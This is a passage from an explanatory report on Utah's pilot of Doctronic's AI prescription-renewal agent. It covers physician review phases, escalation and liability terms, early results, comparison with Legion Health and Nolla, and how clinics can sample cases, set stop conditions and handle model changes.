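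In phase 2, physicians review renewals for another 1,000 patients after the orders have gone out. If they found no errors in either phase, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.24%, still slightly above the lisinopril clinic's limit of 1 in 500. Fierce Healthcare, however, describes a plan in which physicians check only 10% of phase 2. They would then have reviewed 350 cases in all and, with no errors found, could rule out only error rates above about 0.85%. The state's letter requires phase 2 reviews "soon after" the prescription, which is more specific than the agreement, which gives no timing, but still open to interpretation.

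### What must go to a person in Utah

Doctronic's agent must escalate complex cases, newer prescriptions at another dose, conflicting information, and signs of a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can send any renewal to a Doctronic physician licensed in Utah, and each AI renewal arrives labeled as such. The pharmacist may therefore be the only professional outside the company who sees the order before the patient takes the drug.

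If the software cannot identify the patient, match the name on the label or read the prescription, the agent tells the patient that it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support instead of referring the case to a clinician. This guards against renewing a drug for the wrong person, but a woman with a torn label and two days of tablets left needs a clinician more than technical support.

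### Who is liable

The agreement treats professional discipline and compensation separately. Utah's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic over the AI's renewals as long as the company keeps to the terms. It also won't discipline a clinician for being the named prescriber if she relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient, so a clinician who never looks at the case owns the decision in name only. Injured patients keep all their legal remedies, including the right to sue, and Doctronic must protect the two state agencies from any claims.

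Doctronic's terms of service tried to limit the company's liability to patients. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and to a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the medical board, lists updated liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

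Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI. "We will take the risk," its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said, according to IT Brief UK. Insurance makes it more likely that a patient who wins a claim will be paid, but it doesn't settle whether she would win. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. She adds in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out liability for AI, mostly because no one has yet brought the question to them.

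### Results and changes so far

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic rated the risk of each disagreement between the AI and a physician, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

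The absence of reported incidents is only modestly reassuring. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but the patient's own doctor isn't notified of the renewal. If that doctor finds high potassium two months later, she has no obvious reason to tell the company.

The five-month figures reveal more about what the agent lacks. TechTarget reports that the first physician did not endorse 9% of recommended renewals because she wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician usually thought the request unnecessary, but could not supply the missing result. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, but this is less reassuring because they did not have the full record.

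In May the office proposed stricter rules for several drugs, after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had raised concerns.

| Drugs | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other drugs for irregular heartbeats | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and surgery, and send any "yes" to a physician. Limit the first fill to 30 days, require a visit at about day 90 and keep current laboratory values on file |
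| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew a short tapering course. For long-term prednisone, require a visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug | Have a basic blood panel on file within 30 days of the first refill and require a visit at day 90 |

According to the slides, the state removed one drug and clarified the process for others. By August the list had 191 drugs, so the removed drug was presumably flecainide.

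These rules are sensible, but they undermine part of the memo's reasoning. The office recommended against requiring access to patients' health records, partly because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It then asked for laboratory values before the renewal of four drugs on that list. The list also includes lisinopril and spironolactone, which can both raise potassium, but the memo contains no special rule for either.

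### The objections and the state's replies

Eleven of the medical board's 14 members signed the April letter calling for suspension. The state refused the next day, mainly because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. It also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and help assess future proposals. Fierce Healthcare reports that the two sides have since formed a joint working group. The refusal was reasonable for phase 1, but the state's reply does not resolve the board's main worry, which was about an AI renewing prescriptions without a clinician.

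Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy organization, also supported the suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. But Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Lance Downing, a doctor who practices at Stanford, does not consider the pilot a major concern.

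The state's best argument is that renewals outside the pilot often happen without a full review of the patient's records either. Doctors who cover for colleagues often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's own file. A strict requirement for records would also exclude many of the patients the pilot might help most, since by one estimate about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

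The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her, but a long record matters most in chronic disease. An emergency refill is also meant to supply the patient until someone reaches the prescriber, whereas an AI renewal may replace that contact.

Under the office's compromise, Doctronic would recommend on a patient's first or second visit that she share her record or book a free video appointment. If she declined, it would record her reason and could still renew the drug. This seems fair for hay fever tablets, but when a drug's safety depends on a blood test, it leaves the decision to the patient, the person least able to judge what the missing result might show.

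### Two services with pass marks

Utah has since authorized other companies on somewhat tighter terms. Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, while Nolla issues first prescriptions for acne after patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives Legion's terms, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives Nolla's.

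| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians independently |
| Later review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| After that | 5–10% a month | A random monthly sample | 10% a month, plus every escalation and side effect |
| Condition for moving on | Consistent safety, with no figure | Over 98% agreement with physicians, then over 99% | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval |

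Doctronic's 91% agreement would fail both of the other companies' tests, and even the 97% it reached with a second physician's opinion would fail Legion's. The comparison is rough, because Doctronic handles many more kinds of drug and the companies may count requests for more information differently. But if Doctronic had signed Legion's terms, which set the required number in advance, nobody would have to debate whether its early results were good enough to move on.

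The pass marks are less strict than they look. To exceed 98% agreement in 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements, but even with four, the true disagreement rate could be about 3.6%. For Nolla, the true rate of serious adverse events could be 3% even if none occur among 100 patients. Its first stage may also last only four weeks, which is too short to reveal slower side effects. A target for agreement also gives a company reason to prefer reviewers who tend to agree. Nolla's use of two independent physicians offers some protection, as long as neither sees the other's answer first.

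Mello's warning about "scope creep", in which approval of one narrow use quickly leads to many others, applies to both services. Stanford Law School cites Legion as a sign of how fast this expansion is happening. The state replies that Legion's agent is narrower than Doctronic's. It cannot handle benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must stop if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Nolla defends its choice of acne by saying the condition is well understood and low-risk.

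Each defense is fair on its own. But in January the state presented an AI that could only renew existing prescriptions, and by October it had approved one that writes new prescriptions. In its slides, the state asks the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. The state will find it hard to examine each of those as closely as the first.

### Sampling the cases that nobody flagged

Once physicians stop reviewing every case, the easiest cases to check are those already flagged, such as escalations and complaints. These deserve review, but a missed escalation is usually not flagged, so a clinic that reviews only flagged cases could record no missed escalations for years even though they are occurring.

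Utah's third phase includes a monthly sample of all renewals and a quarterly analysis of escalated cases. A clinic should keep the two sets of results separate. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a month, recommending 720 renewals and escalating 280, the same proportions as in Utah. Reviewers check a tenth of each group and find one wrong renewal among 72 and seven needless escalations among 28, which suggests about 10 wrong renewals and 70 needless escalations in total. A combined figure of 8 errors in 100 would hide how many were wrong renewals, which are more dangerous. That figure might even improve if the developer changed the rule so that the agent escalated less often, because needless escalations could fall by more than wrong renewals rose.

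A small sample detects only large changes. If the lisinopril clinic's pharmacist checks 20 renewals a week, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week after the error rate jumps to 5%, and an 87% chance within two weeks. She could miss a rise from 0.2% to 1% for months. She can improve her chances by checking a second sample, drawn from patients who use several clinics or have a duplicate record. She has to report that sample separately, because its error rate will be higher than that of the service as a whole.

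### Override rates and review times

The clinic should also record how often physicians change or reject drafts. A fall in that figure can mean better drafts or less careful reviewers, and review times help distinguish the two. Suppose the lisinopril physicians review about 240 drafts a month, usually change or reject 12, and spend five minutes on each draft. One month they change or reject only three. Chance alone would produce a number that low well under 1% of the time. The drafts have probably improved if the median review still takes five minutes, but if it has fallen to 90 seconds, the physicians have probably stopped opening the record. The clinic can then use the planted errors to check whether they are missing more.

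Figures such as review time and override rate work best for checking the service, rather than for judging individual physicians. Physicians ranked by review time would start leaving drafts open while they did other things, and those praised for low override rates would override less often. A rise in overrides also needs investigation, since it may mean only that a stricter physician has joined the rota.

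### Stop conditions and their owners

Either Doctronic or the state can end the Utah agreement at any time, for any reason. The state can also demand more detailed reports and a plan to fix a problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. These powers are strong, but the agreement doesn't specify any result that would require someone to use them. An official who wanted to pause the service after three wrong renewals would have to argue that three was too many, and the company would probably have figures to show otherwise.

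A stop condition settles that argument beforehand. The lisinopril clinic might use these:

| Signal | Limit | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | None received for four working hours | The agent stops drafting | Duty physician |
| Missed escalations | One confirmed case | Staff take over all lisinopril renewals that day | Clinical safety officer |
| Wrong renewals in the pharmacist's sample | Two in a quarter | Staff take over until somebody finds the cause | Lead pharmacist |
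| Planted errors missed | Seven of the latest 60 | A second physician checks every draft | Medical director |
| Median review time | Under two minutes for a week | The daily cap falls from 12 drafts to 6 | Medical director |

The fourth limit comes from the clinic's acceptance test, in which physicians missed six of 60 planted errors. A seventh miss would raise the cautious estimate of wrong renewals to just above 1 in 500. Even with an error planted in one draft in 20, planting 60 errors would take 100 working days, so the clinic needs to track review times for an earlier warning.

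The third limit, two errors in a quarter, catches more real problems than a limit of three but also causes more false stops. The pharmacist checks about 260 renewals a quarter. If the true error rate is an acceptable 1 in 500, she will find two or more errors in about one of every ten quarters, and the clinic will stop the agent unnecessarily. A limit of three would cause a false stop in only about one of every 60 quarters. But if the error rate rose to 2%, a limit of two would catch the rise in 97% of quarters, compared with 89% for a limit of three. The lower limit seems better for lisinopril, because staff can take over renewals for a week without much harm.

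### When a change reopens acceptance

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and regularly updating its safety settings. The agreement does not require the count of 250 to restart after such an update. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications, since physicians judged many of its escalations too cautious. That may well help patients, but the agent would then escalate less than the one whose first renewals physicians reviewed. The state says it is in no rush for the agent to become less cautious.

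A clinic can decide in advance which evidence each kind of change puts in doubt, so it doesn't have to repeat every test after every change.

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New model version | The written emergency cases and a silent comparison with the old version |
| Different escalation threshold | The escalation tests and the estimate of physicians' workload |
| New laboratory software | Record matching, missing results and the off switch |
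| New guideline, such as potassium tests every three months | Pairs of cases on either side of the new limit |
| New review screen, or less time per draft | The joint test of agent and physician |
| New drug, or orders sent without approval | A new acceptance sheet |

The silent comparison lets the clinic check a model update with fairly little work. Both versions draft a decision on the same 600 requests, and only the old version's drafts reach the physician. If the two agree on 585, pharmacists need to judge only the other 15. The comparison cannot reveal errors that both versions make, so it depends on the original acceptance being sound. The clinic still has to rerun the emergency cases, because newer models do not always recognize more emergencies than older ones.

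The clinic can only review changes it knows about. Many agents run on a model from another company, which may replace it without telling the clinic. The contract should require notice, and the log should record the model version for every draft. The clinic can also run the same 20 test cases every morning. If the answers suddenly differ, it has reason to call the developer before the day's first renewal.

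The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a related arrangement for medical devices. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed a developer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to market a device. According to FDA guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application if they pass the plan's tests. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application. A plan for a renewal agent might cover retraining the part that reads drug labels and require a minimum accuracy on a fixed set of photographs. The developer would find it much harder to justify a plan that included removing the physician's approval, because that changes how people use the device.

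The arrangement applies only to products that go through FDA review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene in Utah, so the state and the company have to agree on their own rules for changes. Even for an authorized device, the developer's plan covers only changes the developer makes. If the local laboratory starts reporting potassium under a new code and the agent can no longer find it, the clinic has to notice and rerun its tests of the agent.
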